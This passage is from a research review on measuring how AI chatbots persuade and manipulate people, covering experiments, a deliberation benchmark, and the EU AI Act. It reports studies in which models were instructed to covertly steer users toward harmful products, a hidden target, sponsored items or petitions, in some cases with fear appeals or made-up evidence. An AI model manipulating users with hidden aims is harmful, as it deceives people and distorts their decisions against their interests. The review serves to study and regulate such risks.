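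The highest figure comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), in which a chatbot argued for a more favourable view of immigration. Its effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on the study's scale, with a standard error of about 0.03 for both measurements. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covered British policy issues, and the figure for the election experiments comes from a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. The topics and questions differ too much to treat the rows as a single curve, but every effect shrank substantially without disappearing.

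The longest follow-up is also the least certain. Among the 2,782 people who answered again, mostly about ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered this follow-up, but their control group lived through the same ten months, so ordinary drift is unlikely to explain the remaining 1.9 points.

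Fading could explain some of the gap between the open and covert effects in Kalla's experiment, but not most of it. The open conversation came after the eight weeks, when some of the covert arguments would have been weeks old. If only 40% of the open conversation's effect remained after a month, it would be 0.14 SD, still four times the covert effect.

### When participants can see the persuasion

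Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, and those who want to be helpful can give the answer they think is expected. Comparing opposing chatbots doesn't remove this effect, because helpful participants would move toward Harris in one group and toward Trump in the other, and the gap between the groups would include both movements. Comparing against a control group that does something unrelated doesn't help much either. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the control groups watched a nonpolitical video or looked at a blank page, which gave them no reason to change their answers about immigration or the minimum wage.

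People in Kalla's covert group had much less basis for guessing what the study was testing, because they weren't told that the chatbot favored a side. Demand effects may therefore explain part of the difference between 0.36 and 0.034 SD. The size of that part is unclear because the two groups also encountered different amounts of persuasion. Assigning people to discuss the policy with a chatbot that argues covertly would separate the effect of openness from the effect of exposure.

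*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) provides some evidence that openness about a chatbot's purpose does not simply inflate measured persuasion. Before the conversation, some participants saw a card disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent and exact instructions. If participants were mostly trying to please the researchers, the card should have increased measured persuasion, because they then knew what the chatbot was supposed to achieve. Instead, it reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of 60 British policy issues. The agreement across issues is weaker evidence than it looks, since the statistical method pulls each issue's estimate toward the average. The researchers had also picked issues on which AI had been especially persuasive before.

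The card could have given people a good reason to distrust the arguments while also making some of them more eager to comply. The result shows that distrust had the larger effect, but it doesn't rule out compliance. Some participants may also have resisted to show that they couldn't be swayed, which would be a demand effect in the opposite direction.

Hackenburg and colleagues instead argue that effects lasting for months are hard to reconcile with people merely telling researchers what they want to hear. This is convincing for the 1.9 points that lasted, because after ten months people could remember which side their partner had taken, but few would still feel obliged to agree with it. The argument is much weaker for the 11 points that disappeared, which could have reflected politeness, a fresh memory of one side's arguments, or a real change of mind that wore off.

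The comparison with human persuaders is less vulnerable to this problem, because people who want to please can do so whether a human or an AI is arguing. It is still vulnerable, though, because a partner who produces 300 words in a second is easy to recognise as a machine, and a large number of claims makes it more obvious which answer would count as being persuaded.

### From assigned conversations to an electorate

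Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force their users into an openly persuasive conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, observe that most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes under enforced exposure. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* separates receiving a message from accepting it. An assigned conversation guarantees that people receive the message and measures only whether they accept it, so the result poorly predicts what happens when people can ignore the message. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this, noting that 14 minutes of sustained text conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey and that reach may matter more than persuasiveness.

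"Enforced" is a little too strong for some of these studies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, participants could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average. People seem willing to continue a political conversation with a chatbot once it has begun. These participants had signed up for a study, though, so the result doesn't show whether people would start such a conversation on their own.

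Other writers have gone further than Kalla. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, says outright that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the world, and argues that if it did, successful AI persuasion would be visible by now. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks a similar view is probably right but stresses how difficult it is to know. Linch's more cautious version is easier to defend, because an election has no control group and nobody could see a one-point shift on one issue in its result. The lack of visible cases is good evidence against enormous effects but almost no evidence against small ones.

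Whether small effects matter depends on how many people they reach and whether they move people in the same direction. If a chatbot with ten million users moved them by one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, the net change would be 100,000 answers. A chatbot that argued against each user's existing view, as Kalla's did, would move supporters one way and opponents the other, and in an evenly divided population the two shifts would roughly cancel. A company or government that wanted a particular outcome would argue for one side only. It could also cover many subjects, so that more conversations gave it a chance to persuade. The experiment tested neither of these changes, and the 100,000 figure depends on the one-point effect being real, which is uncertain for an effect this small.

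More capable systems would do more to make people accept a message than to make them receive it. If a better model doubled the effect on everyone who raised the policy, the average effect in Kalla's experiment would rise from 0.034 to about 0.07 SD, still a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. Doubling the number of people reached would raise the average just as much and might be easier, for instance with a chatbot that steers the conversation toward its subject. But users would then be more likely to notice, and the disclosure-card experiment suggests that noticing weakens the persuasion.

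CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that campaigns in the American midterm elections were experimenting with AI text messages, mostly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Unlike the covert arguments, these texts arrive without the recipient raising the subject. Recipients can also delete them, whereas participants in the assigned conversations had agreed to talk. Neither 0.034 nor 0.36 SD is therefore an estimate of the texts' effect. To estimate it, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters to text and later survey everyone on the list, including those who never replied.

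## Choices, petitions and donations after talking with an AI

People can change a rating after a conversation without changing what they do, so several teams have measured what people choose, sign or donate after talking with an AI. Their results differ, probably in large part because the researchers gave the AI different instructions. In one experiment, AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. In another, AI advice made no detectable difference to how much people gave to charity. Even the large effects don't show that anyone's preferences changed, because people may sign a petition for a cause they already supported, or simply because someone asked.

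### Choosing for an imaginary customer

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people rate options from 1 to 10 before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with GPT-4o. Half considered buying a fitness tracker, choosing a weight-loss medication or picking a website for buying clothes. The others considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend or criticism at work. Each scenario had a prewritten request from an imaginary user and four options. One option suited the request best, and the researchers designed the other three to be harmful. In the purchase scenarios, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that was overpriced and one that required a subscription.

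Sabour and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of three agents. They instructed the neutral agent to give unbiased help in the user's interest. The manipulative agent had a secret target among the harmful options and was told it would earn 100 points for steering the user there, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. The third agent had the same target and a list of manipulation strategies taken from psychology. The researchers treated a person's top-rated option as their choice.

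| Scenarios | Agent | Shifted toward the best option | Shifted toward a harmful option | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Neutral | 31.7% | 28.3% | 40.0% |
| Purchases | Manipulative | 5.3% | 61.4% | 33.3% |
| Purchases | Manipulative, with strategies | 4.4% | 59.6% | 36.0% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 28.2% | 12.8% | 59.0% |
| Emotional | Manipulative | 11.7% | 42.3% | 45.9% |
| Emotional | Manipulative, with strategies | 13.0% | 41.5% | 45.5% |

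The abstract gives 35.8% for harmful shifts in purchases with the neutral agent, but only 28.3% is consistent with the other figures in that row. Each participant rated three scenarios, and the published tests treat those ratings as independent. Even if one person's three answers carried no more information than a single answer, the rates of harmful shifts with the neutral and manipulative agents would still differ by about three standard errors in each domain.

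People changed 60% of their purchase choices after talking with the neutral agent, compared with 67% after talking with the manipulative one. The manipulation hardly affected how often people changed their choice, but it had a large effect on which option they ended up choosing.

Comparing the two agents removes the effects of rating the options twice, discussing them for ten turns and regression toward the mean. But the neutral agent also pushed people toward the best option, so the comparison does not show how manipulation differs from no influence. For purchases, the best option's average rating rose by 1.00 point with the neutral agent and fell by 0.60 with the manipulative one, so the neutral agent's help produced more than half of the 1.60-point gap. The ratings of the secret target are a cleaner measure of manipulation. They rose by 1.50 points with the manipulative agent and by 0.21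 with the neutral one, a difference of about half an SD. No group rated the options twice without a conversation, so we can't tell how much of the 60% was ordinary instability. The researchers also did not question anyone again later.

People probably had no firm preferences about the purchase options before the conversation. The neutral group's first ratings averaged 6.2 for the best option and 5.5 for the secret target, and individual ratings had standard deviations of about 2.3 to 2.6. Sabour and colleagues had left out brand names so that people would not favour a product they knew. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes the preferences a chatbot is least likely to change. People had more experience to draw on in the emotional scenarios, and they kept their first choice more often. Sabour and colleagues suggest that people trust AI more about quantifiable matters, but Hoeffler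 and Ariely's view that experience makes preferences stable would explain the pattern just as well.

Participants were also judging what would suit somebody else. A person who switches to the overpriced tracker has changed her belief about which product meets the request, but not necessarily what she wants herself, and perhaps only because the agent described the tracker misleadingly. The agent with strategies made up evidence in about 4% of its replies about purchases. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot with a hidden aim can steer a decision, but many participants had barely begun to make that decision.

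### A one-sided chat against one-sided cards

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave a position from 0 to 100 on a public policy, on how to divide money between two invented funds, or on two invented food supplements. They then either talked with the model Gemini 3 Pro or turned over information cards, both of which favoured one side. One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear. Another had the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. The table, calculated from the published counts and odds ratios, shows how many people who started on the opposite side ended up on the favoured one.

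| Subject | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Because the table includes only people who began on the other side, noise raises every figure in it, and only the differences between columns are informative. Those differences estimate what a conversation adds to a one-sided leaflet. The experiments had no comparison group that received neutral information or no information, so they can't show how far the model moved people from where they would otherwise have been.

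Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios relative to the cards and conclude that the model was least effective on health. That result depends partly on how well the cards worked on their own. The model told to manipulate converted 55% of opponents on supplements and 49% on policy, but its odds ratio was lower for supplements (1.42) than for policy (2.10) because the supplement cards, which contained what looked like reviews from a focus group, already worked well. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger baseline may explain some of the difference.

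Participants could then back their final position with money. In the policy experiments, they could donate part of a bonus to a campaign group that shared their final view. About 12% did so after reading the cards and just under 15% after talking with either version of the model, a difference that was not statistically significant. For supplements, 10% to 11% of each group paid for a trial. In the investment experiments, 52% of those who read the cards staked their bonus on their chosen plan, compared with 60% and 62% of those who talked with the two versions of the model.

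That last increase is real, but it is not clear what it means. Participants staked money on whichever plan they had settled on, so someone who rejected the model's advice and became more confident in her own plan would also count toward it. In addition, the investment question asked which division would earn the most over five years, so the answer is a forecast, not a preference.

Differences between countries are a further reason not to infer behaviour from ratings. Participants in India were less likely than British and American participants to strengthen their positions on policy and supplements, but more likely to commit to an action. This comparison pools people who saw cards with people who talked to the model, so it is evidence about how ratings relate to actions, not about the AI's effect.

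### A name on a real petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured whether people signed a real petition after talking with an AI, an act with consequences outside the experiment. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults in two experiments. Some participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI model instructed to get them to sign a petition, on a subject such as electoral reform or pig welfare, without revealing that aim. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject, such as recycling. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

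The persuasive conversations raised the petition signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. In the second, they also raised average support for the petition by 0.15 SD, less than half the effect one open conversation had on political attitudes in Kalla's experiment.

Before being asked to sign the petition, the treatment group spent seven minutes discussing its subject with an AI that was trying to persuade them to sign, while the control group had no such discussion. The 19.7-point difference therefore includes the effects of hearing about the cause, thinking about it and receiving a direct request, any of which a human canvasser could also have produced.

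Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. How much a condition raised support for a petition was only weakly correlated with how much it raised signing (0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

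These correlations often have wide margins of error. With only 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.5 and +0.5, and with eight conditions the range is wider still. The eight effects on signing were also close together, and judging by the published test statistic, sampling error accounts for about a third of their spread. A real relationship would therefore be hard to detect. The correlations also compare conditions rather than people, so we can't infer from them whether the individuals who came to support a petition more were the ones who signed it.

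Every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points, but the effects on support ranged from only 0.02 to 0.25 SD, and some were not statistically significant. So at least one strategy produced many extra signatures without detectably changing people's support for the petition.

### How someone can sign without wanting it more

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a person signs if

w + a > c,

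where w is how much she wants the cause to succeed, a is the pull of a direct request and c is the cost of signing, including the trouble of typing and the emails that will follow. In the invented figures below, the cost is 7 and the conversation adds a pull of 2.

| Person | w before | Would sign before? | w after | w + a after | Signs after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 6 | No | 6 | 8 | Yes |
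| Sceptic | 2 | No | 4 | 6 | No |

After talking with an AI, a supporter of a cause may sign a petition although she wants the same thing as before, while a sceptic may come to want the cause to succeed much more but not sign. A researcher who judged preference change by signatures could wrongly conclude that the AI had changed the supporter's preferences and not the sceptic's.

Hackenburg and colleagues found this pattern when they divided participants by their earlier views. The effect on attitudes came mostly from people who had not supported the petition, while the effect on signing, which they call mobilisation, came mostly from people who had. This analysis was exploratory, and a real change in supporters could also produce part of the pattern. If the conversation had raised w by 2 for everybody, the supporter would still have crossed the line and the sceptic would not. But supporters'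 attitudes should then have risen too. Supporters had less room to move up the seven-point scale, though Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it did not explain the result.

A shift that depends on the request is a context effect under the definitions used here, even if the supporter really signs the petition. An economist who infers preferences from choices might object that she now prefers signing to not signing, so her preference has changed by definition. That is true just after a conversation partner has asked her to sign, but her choice is weak evidence of whether she would sign the same petition if she came across it alone next month.

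One measure comes closer to a ranking. At the end of the first experiment, participants could redirect money raised for the petition's sponsor to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator, and neither option cost them anything. People who had talked with the persuasive AI were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money with the sponsor. A similar choice in the second experiment produced a difference of 6.1 points. These choices are harder to explain as mere generosity or willingness to give time. But the AI had discussed only one of the two options, and people who have just signed an organisation's petition may feel awkward about taking its money away.

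### Fundraisers and a £1 bonus

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested charitable giving in their comparison of AI with expert human persuaders. After a text conversation, the 2,888 participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some talked with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Others talked with one of 18 professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. A control group discussed a non-political subject with an AI.

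Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p, and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 points. The difference between them was 14.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Both groups heard an appeal for the same charity, so being asked to give and thinking about children in need can't explain this difference. The petition experiments could not rule out those explanations. But the difference may not be specific to AI. In the earlier experiments on attitudes, AI lost its advantage when it had to write as briefly and slowly as a person, and nobody repeated that test with donations. The fundraisers might also do better face to face than by typing.

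About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on this second choice. The difference between the two groups had shrunk to 1.4 points (interval −2.2 to +5.0), so at most about a third of the original gap could plausibly have remained.

If the conversation had caused a lasting increase in how much people cared about the charity, a second request would have been a good opportunity to show it. The simplest explanation is that most people had been responding to the appeal itself, which was over. But a real change could also have worn off during those months. It might even have lasted without leading to another donation, if people who gave the first time felt they had done their share.

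### Advice from an AI that nobody told to persuade

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no such increase in giving. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and said how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed their decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. On average, they chose to give £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant.

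The three experiments with real consequences asked the AI to do different things.

| Experiment | The AI's instructions | Comparison group | The act | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petitions | Get the person to sign, without revealing the aim | Chat about a neutral subject | Signing with name and email | +12.8 and +19.7 points |
| Fundraising | Persuade the person to donate | Chat about a non-political subject | Giving part of a £1 bonus | +21.3 points |
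| Lottery | Advise on the decision | No conversation | Promising part of a £97 prize | −£4.60, or −4.7 points |

In the lottery experiment, which tested ordinary advice, the AI affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. When asked to make the decision itself, the model gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it named an amount only 64% of the time, and those amounts averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. An adviser that mostly approves of what people already intend will not change the average donation much, however persuasive it could be with other instructions.

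The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Donations had an SD of about £24, and the published test statistic implies a standard error of about £2.90 for the difference between AI advice and no advice. The true difference would have to be about £8, or a third of an SD, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 SD, a little under £5, was less than 40%.

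The approximate 95% interval for the effect of AI advice runs from −£10 to +£1. An increase of 21 percentage points, as in the fundraising experiment, would be about £20 on a prize of £97, so the data clearly rule out an effect that large for this kind of advice. They do not rule out that the AI made people a good deal less generous.

Maier and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were 2.4 times as likely if AI advice had no effect as they were under the alternative, which is weak evidence for no effect. The alternative was also easy to outperform because it gave a 50% probability to effects larger than 0.7 SD in either direction, so the result is little evidence against an effect of 0.2 SD.

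The comparison between AI and human advice is more precise because people in both groups had named a provisional amount before the conversation, and that amount strongly predicted the final one. Adjusting for it cuts the standard error to roughly £1.60, so the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of about £4.50. The group without advice gave no provisional amount, so comparisons with it cannot be adjusted in the same way. The advice groups therefore differed from that group both in receiving advice and in having already named an amount, and someone who has written down £40 may be reluctant to change it.

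Some large individual changes don't show in the averages. Two people who received AI advice and three who received human advice changed their amount by more than £50, and four of the five lowered it. Participants rated the AI's advice 0.91 SD more convincing than the human advice, but the donations did not differ detectably. A researcher who had asked only how convincing the advice was would have expected a sizeable effect on giving.

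In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), donations did not differ significantly among people who talked with chatbots with eight different personality styles (p = 0.07). This could mean that none of the styles worked or that they all worked about equally well, as the petition strategies did.

### A change that one act does not show

A changed preference can also fail to appear in behaviour. Someone who comes to care more about malaria may keep the lottery money because her rent is due, then set up a monthly donation when she gets a raise. A single decision depends on many things besides the preference it is supposed to measure, which is partly why behavioural tasks tend to be less reliable than questionnaires.

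Low reliability makes real effects look smaller. If random error inflates the spread of a measure, then

observed standardised effect = true standardised effect × √reliability.

Behavioural tasks about risk have an average reliability of 0.25. At that reliability, a true change of 0.3 SD would appear as 0.15 SD, and detecting it would take about four times as many people. Nobody has measured the reliability of the lottery decision, but if it were also 0.25, the experiment would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting such a change. Finding no effect on one donation is weak evidence that nobody's preferences changed.

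Behaviour does have an advantage over ratings when agreeing requires giving something up. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) had people choose from a set of products, a random fifth of them sponsored. Because sponsorship was random, people's existing tastes would have led them to choose a sponsored product about 20% of the time. With a search page, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored products. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning to the chatbot lowered this only to 55.5%.

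Salvi and colleagues point out that people who had merely gone along with the chatbot should readily give up the product for cash. An offer of cash is a good test of politeness, since keeping the product means turning down money. But it can't distinguish a new preference from a false belief, because a customer who wrongly thinks the sponsored product is the best one will also refuse the cash.

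## When a real change counts as manipulation

A randomised experiment can show that a chatbot changed what people want without establishing that it manipulated them. Friends, teachers and good books change people's preferences too, often by giving them reasons and information. To call a change manipulation, a researcher also needs to compare it with how people's preferences would have changed under acceptable conditions, such as having accurate information and time to think.

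This baseline and the no-AI baseline can lead to opposite conclusions. In the invented figures below, people rate two electric bicycles after getting no advice, advice from an honest and well-informed shop assistant, or advice from a chatbot. The second bicycle has a faulty battery.

| Bicycle | No advice | Honest assistant | Chatbot | Chatbot minus no advice | Chatbot minus honest assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
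| Sound | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.9 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Faulty battery | 6.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0 | +2.0 |

The chatbot greatly changed ratings of the sound bicycle, but honest advice would have changed them almost as much. It didn't change ratings of the faulty bicycle, whereas honest advice would have lowered them by two points. In Kanwal and Tran's formula for an AI system's influence, the honest assistant would be the reference policy.

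### Chatbots and deliberative polls

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its standard of acceptable change from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss policies in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again.

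The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, each with 393 to 962 participants. Twenty-nine concern taxes, benefits, energy and voting, and 36 concern how chatbots should behave. Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 people in the United States. Each person rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters, chosen at random, discussed the topic for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

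Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations about them. The association was statistically significant for both the American policies (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). If each proposal counted as an independent observation, these p-values would correspond to correlations of a little over 0.4, so the polls would predict less than a fifth of the variation in how much support shifted after the conversations. This estimate is rough because proposals on the same topic are related. Hewitt and colleagues point out that random error in both sets of data makes the agreement look weaker than it is.

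The travel conversations were a sensible control, especially for the chatbot proposals, because using a chatbot could itself change someone's views about chatbots. In that group, the association with the polls was not significant (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). But the group was a third as large as the other, so its average shifts had about 1.7 times as much random error. That would have made a real association harder to detect. A more direct test would subtract the control group's shift on each proposal before comparing the remainder with the polls.

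Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the American policies and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. These averages include any change that would have happened without the AI. In the experiment on feminism, which also used a scale from 0 to 10, the control group's retest correlation implies an average change of about 0.7 points with no AI involved. Much of the 0.94 could therefore be ordinary instability.

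Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences in how the six models affected opinion. However, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the difference between two models on one proposal would have a standard error of 0.28, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a point.

### What agreement with a poll can hide

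Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because people who disagree about a policy can still agree that deliberation is a fair way to form a view on it. But the data record only how far opinions moved and in which direction, and an unfair process can move them the same way. If participants in a poll came to favour new nuclear plants after questioning experts, a chatbot that raised support for the plants with invented safety statistics would still agree with the poll. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the mechanisms may differ, treat agreement as only initial evidence of acceptable influence, and advise against using the benchmark as a training target.

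Shared information could explain the agreement. Many people don't know how ranked-choice voting works, and their opinions may move the same way whether an expert, a chatbot or a leaflet explains it. That would suggest the chatbots gave sound information, but they could still have flattered or pressured people too. The models may also have learned from the polls, since researchers had published results from at least one poll years earlier.

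The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the shifts. If the polls raised support for three proposals by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points and a chatbot raised it by 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, the correlation would be perfect, although the chatbot had added a point to each. One large divergence among dozens of proposals might not lower the correlation much either. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large divergences one by one, especially those that would benefit the company that made the model. Several of the 36 chatbot proposals affect that company's interests, such as whether chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise their replies.

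The polls reduced the spread of opinion (the SD fell by 0.13 points), while the conversations with chatbots increased it by 0.10 to 0.11, which suggests that the two processes are not the same. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change detectably after the conversations. Averages can agree despite such differences because opposite movements cancel out. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this. The increase in spread did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it.

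Even close agreement would be reassuring only if deliberative polls are a good standard, which is open to dispute. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of briefing materials is completely neutral and that the ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy. A common objection to group deliberation is that confident speakers can sway people more than good reasons do. If that happened in these polls, part of the narrowing between the parties could reflect social pressure. A chatbot might also diverge from a poll because it gave people better information, and it would then score worse on the benchmark.

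### Judging a change by the person's own standards

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from outright manipulation. They don't define these formally, but they argue that any ethical account has to consider two kinds of preference people have about their own preferences. A meta-preference is about what someone wants to want, as when a person has a racist reaction and wishes she didn't. A preference-change preference is about how she comes to want things. For example, she may be happy for facts to change her mind but object to subliminal images doing so.

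Suppose the commuter would like to become a keen cyclist. If the chatbot makes her one with accurate facts about range and cost, she can accept both the new preference and the method. If it uses invented customer reviews, she gets the preference she hoped for by a method she would reject. A former smoker who reads an accurate description of a new cigarette and starts to crave it has the opposite problem, because the method is acceptable but the preference is unwelcome. Franklin and colleagues hold that good ends do not always justify the means, so on their view the invented reviews would be objectionable even though the commuter is pleased with the result.

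One reason to care about the method of influence comes from the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that unconscious influence interferes with autonomy because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. This rules out subliminal influence but permits learning and deliberate efforts to change one's own character. Used as a test, however, it would classify much ordinary preference formation as manipulation. The students who priced a long shot above the safer bet they had chosen were probably unaware that being asked for a price had changed their ranking, yet nobody had manipulated them.

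A common alternative is to define a person's real interests as what they would want with full information, calm reflection and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues reply that choosing those conditions already involves a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, and a baseline of calm reflection would overrule those preferences. The honest shop assistant therefore isn't a neutral baseline either, although most people would probably accept that baseline for buying a bicycle.

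### When the standards are unstable too

People may also construct these higher-level preferences when asked. Franklin and colleagues observe that people resolve conflicts among their own preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, the people around them and how someone presents the issue. If the commuter says she endorses her new enthusiasm for cycling, that answer may be no more settled than her rating of the bicycle.

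Response error alone could make acceptable influence look like manipulation. Suppose a study counts a change as permissible only if the person approves of both the new preference and the method, and everyone truly approves of both. A flip rate of 23% corresponds to an error rate of 13%. At that error rate, only 76% of people (0.87 × 0.87) would give both approvals, and the other 24% would appear to have been manipulated. With a flip rate of 5%, about 5% of people would wrongly appear to have been manipulated.

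A chatbot could also change the standard by which people judge it. If it persuades the commuter that only closed-minded people worry about where their opinions come from, she may approve of its methods afterwards because of what it told her. Asking her before the conversation which methods she accepts avoids this, but she may have no view on a method such as an emotional appeal until she has experienced it. Advertising or other chatbots may also have shaped her earlier standards.

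Appealing to a higher level of preference doesn't solve the problem, because those preferences can also be constructed or influenced. But a standard that someone stated before a conversation is at least not a product of that conversation, even if its origins are questionable in other ways. It can therefore support the limited claim that the chatbot changed her preference in a way she had said she would not accept. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one, so even that claim would not settle whether she was worse off.

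### The test in the EU AI Act

European law sets a public standard that does not depend on what each person endorses. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) divide the prohibition into four conditions, all of which must hold:

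1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of "materially distorting" behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

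The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* later added two prohibitions to Article 5, on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, but left this one unchanged. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the prohibitions took effect, found that no authority had yet announced enforcing them.

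Article 5(1)(a) concerns decisions, so a change in what someone wants would not be enough if it never affected her behaviour. The European Commission interprets material distortion as substantially reducing people's ability to make informed and autonomous decisions, including by influencing their opinions and beliefs. To make an informed decision, people need to understand the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect their behaviour. The provider does not have to intend the distortion. According to *Recital 29* of the Act, a technique can still fall under the article if people notice it but cannot resist it.

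The third condition depends on what the person would have decided without the technique. The closest experimental comparison is therefore between a chatbot that uses the technique and the same chatbot without it, rather than no chatbot. The experiment that compared manipulative shopping agents with a neutral one came close to this, although its participants were choosing for an imaginary customer and nobody could be harmed.

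Suppose 1,000 people discuss a risky investment with a chatbot that makes false claims about it, and 300 buy. Another 1,000 discuss it with the same chatbot, but it makes no false claims, and 200 buy. If the false claims deterred nobody, they caused 100 of the 300 purchases. This is good evidence that the claims changed decisions, but we can't tell which 100 buyers were affected, and any particular buyer in the first group would probably have bought anyway.

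An authority might not have to identify the people affected. The Commission's guidelines require a plausible causal link between the technique and the behaviour, and enough indication that the system is likely to distort behaviour or is capable of doing so. Authorities should normally consider the average person in the affected group, though they may examine particular people when the manipulation is personalised. In the consumer law that the Commission uses as a model, the average person is a legal benchmark, and no fixed percentage of people has to be affected. A randomised experiment would therefore be strong evidence, but it would not decide the case.

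Such an experiment still wouldn't fully settle the third condition, because better information changes decisions too. Researchers could test whether people's ability to decide had been impaired by checking whether the buyers who heard the false claims understood the investment's risks less well than the others did. The size of a persuasive effect can't substitute for that evidence, because an honest warning might change far more decisions than a lie.

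Because the legal category requires significant harm, it is narrower than manipulation in the ordinary sense. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which it considers unlikely to cause significant harm and therefore outside the prohibition. By Franklin and colleagues' standards, someone who objects to subliminal influence would still have a good case that the chatbot manipulated her, even if she wanted to stop smoking and was glad she did.

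## Designing a study that can separate the two

To separate an AI's influence from ordinary instability, researchers have to measure both with the same questions over the same length of time. Each of the chatbot experiments rules out only some rival explanations, but one study could combine most of their strengths.

### A trial of a commuting assistant

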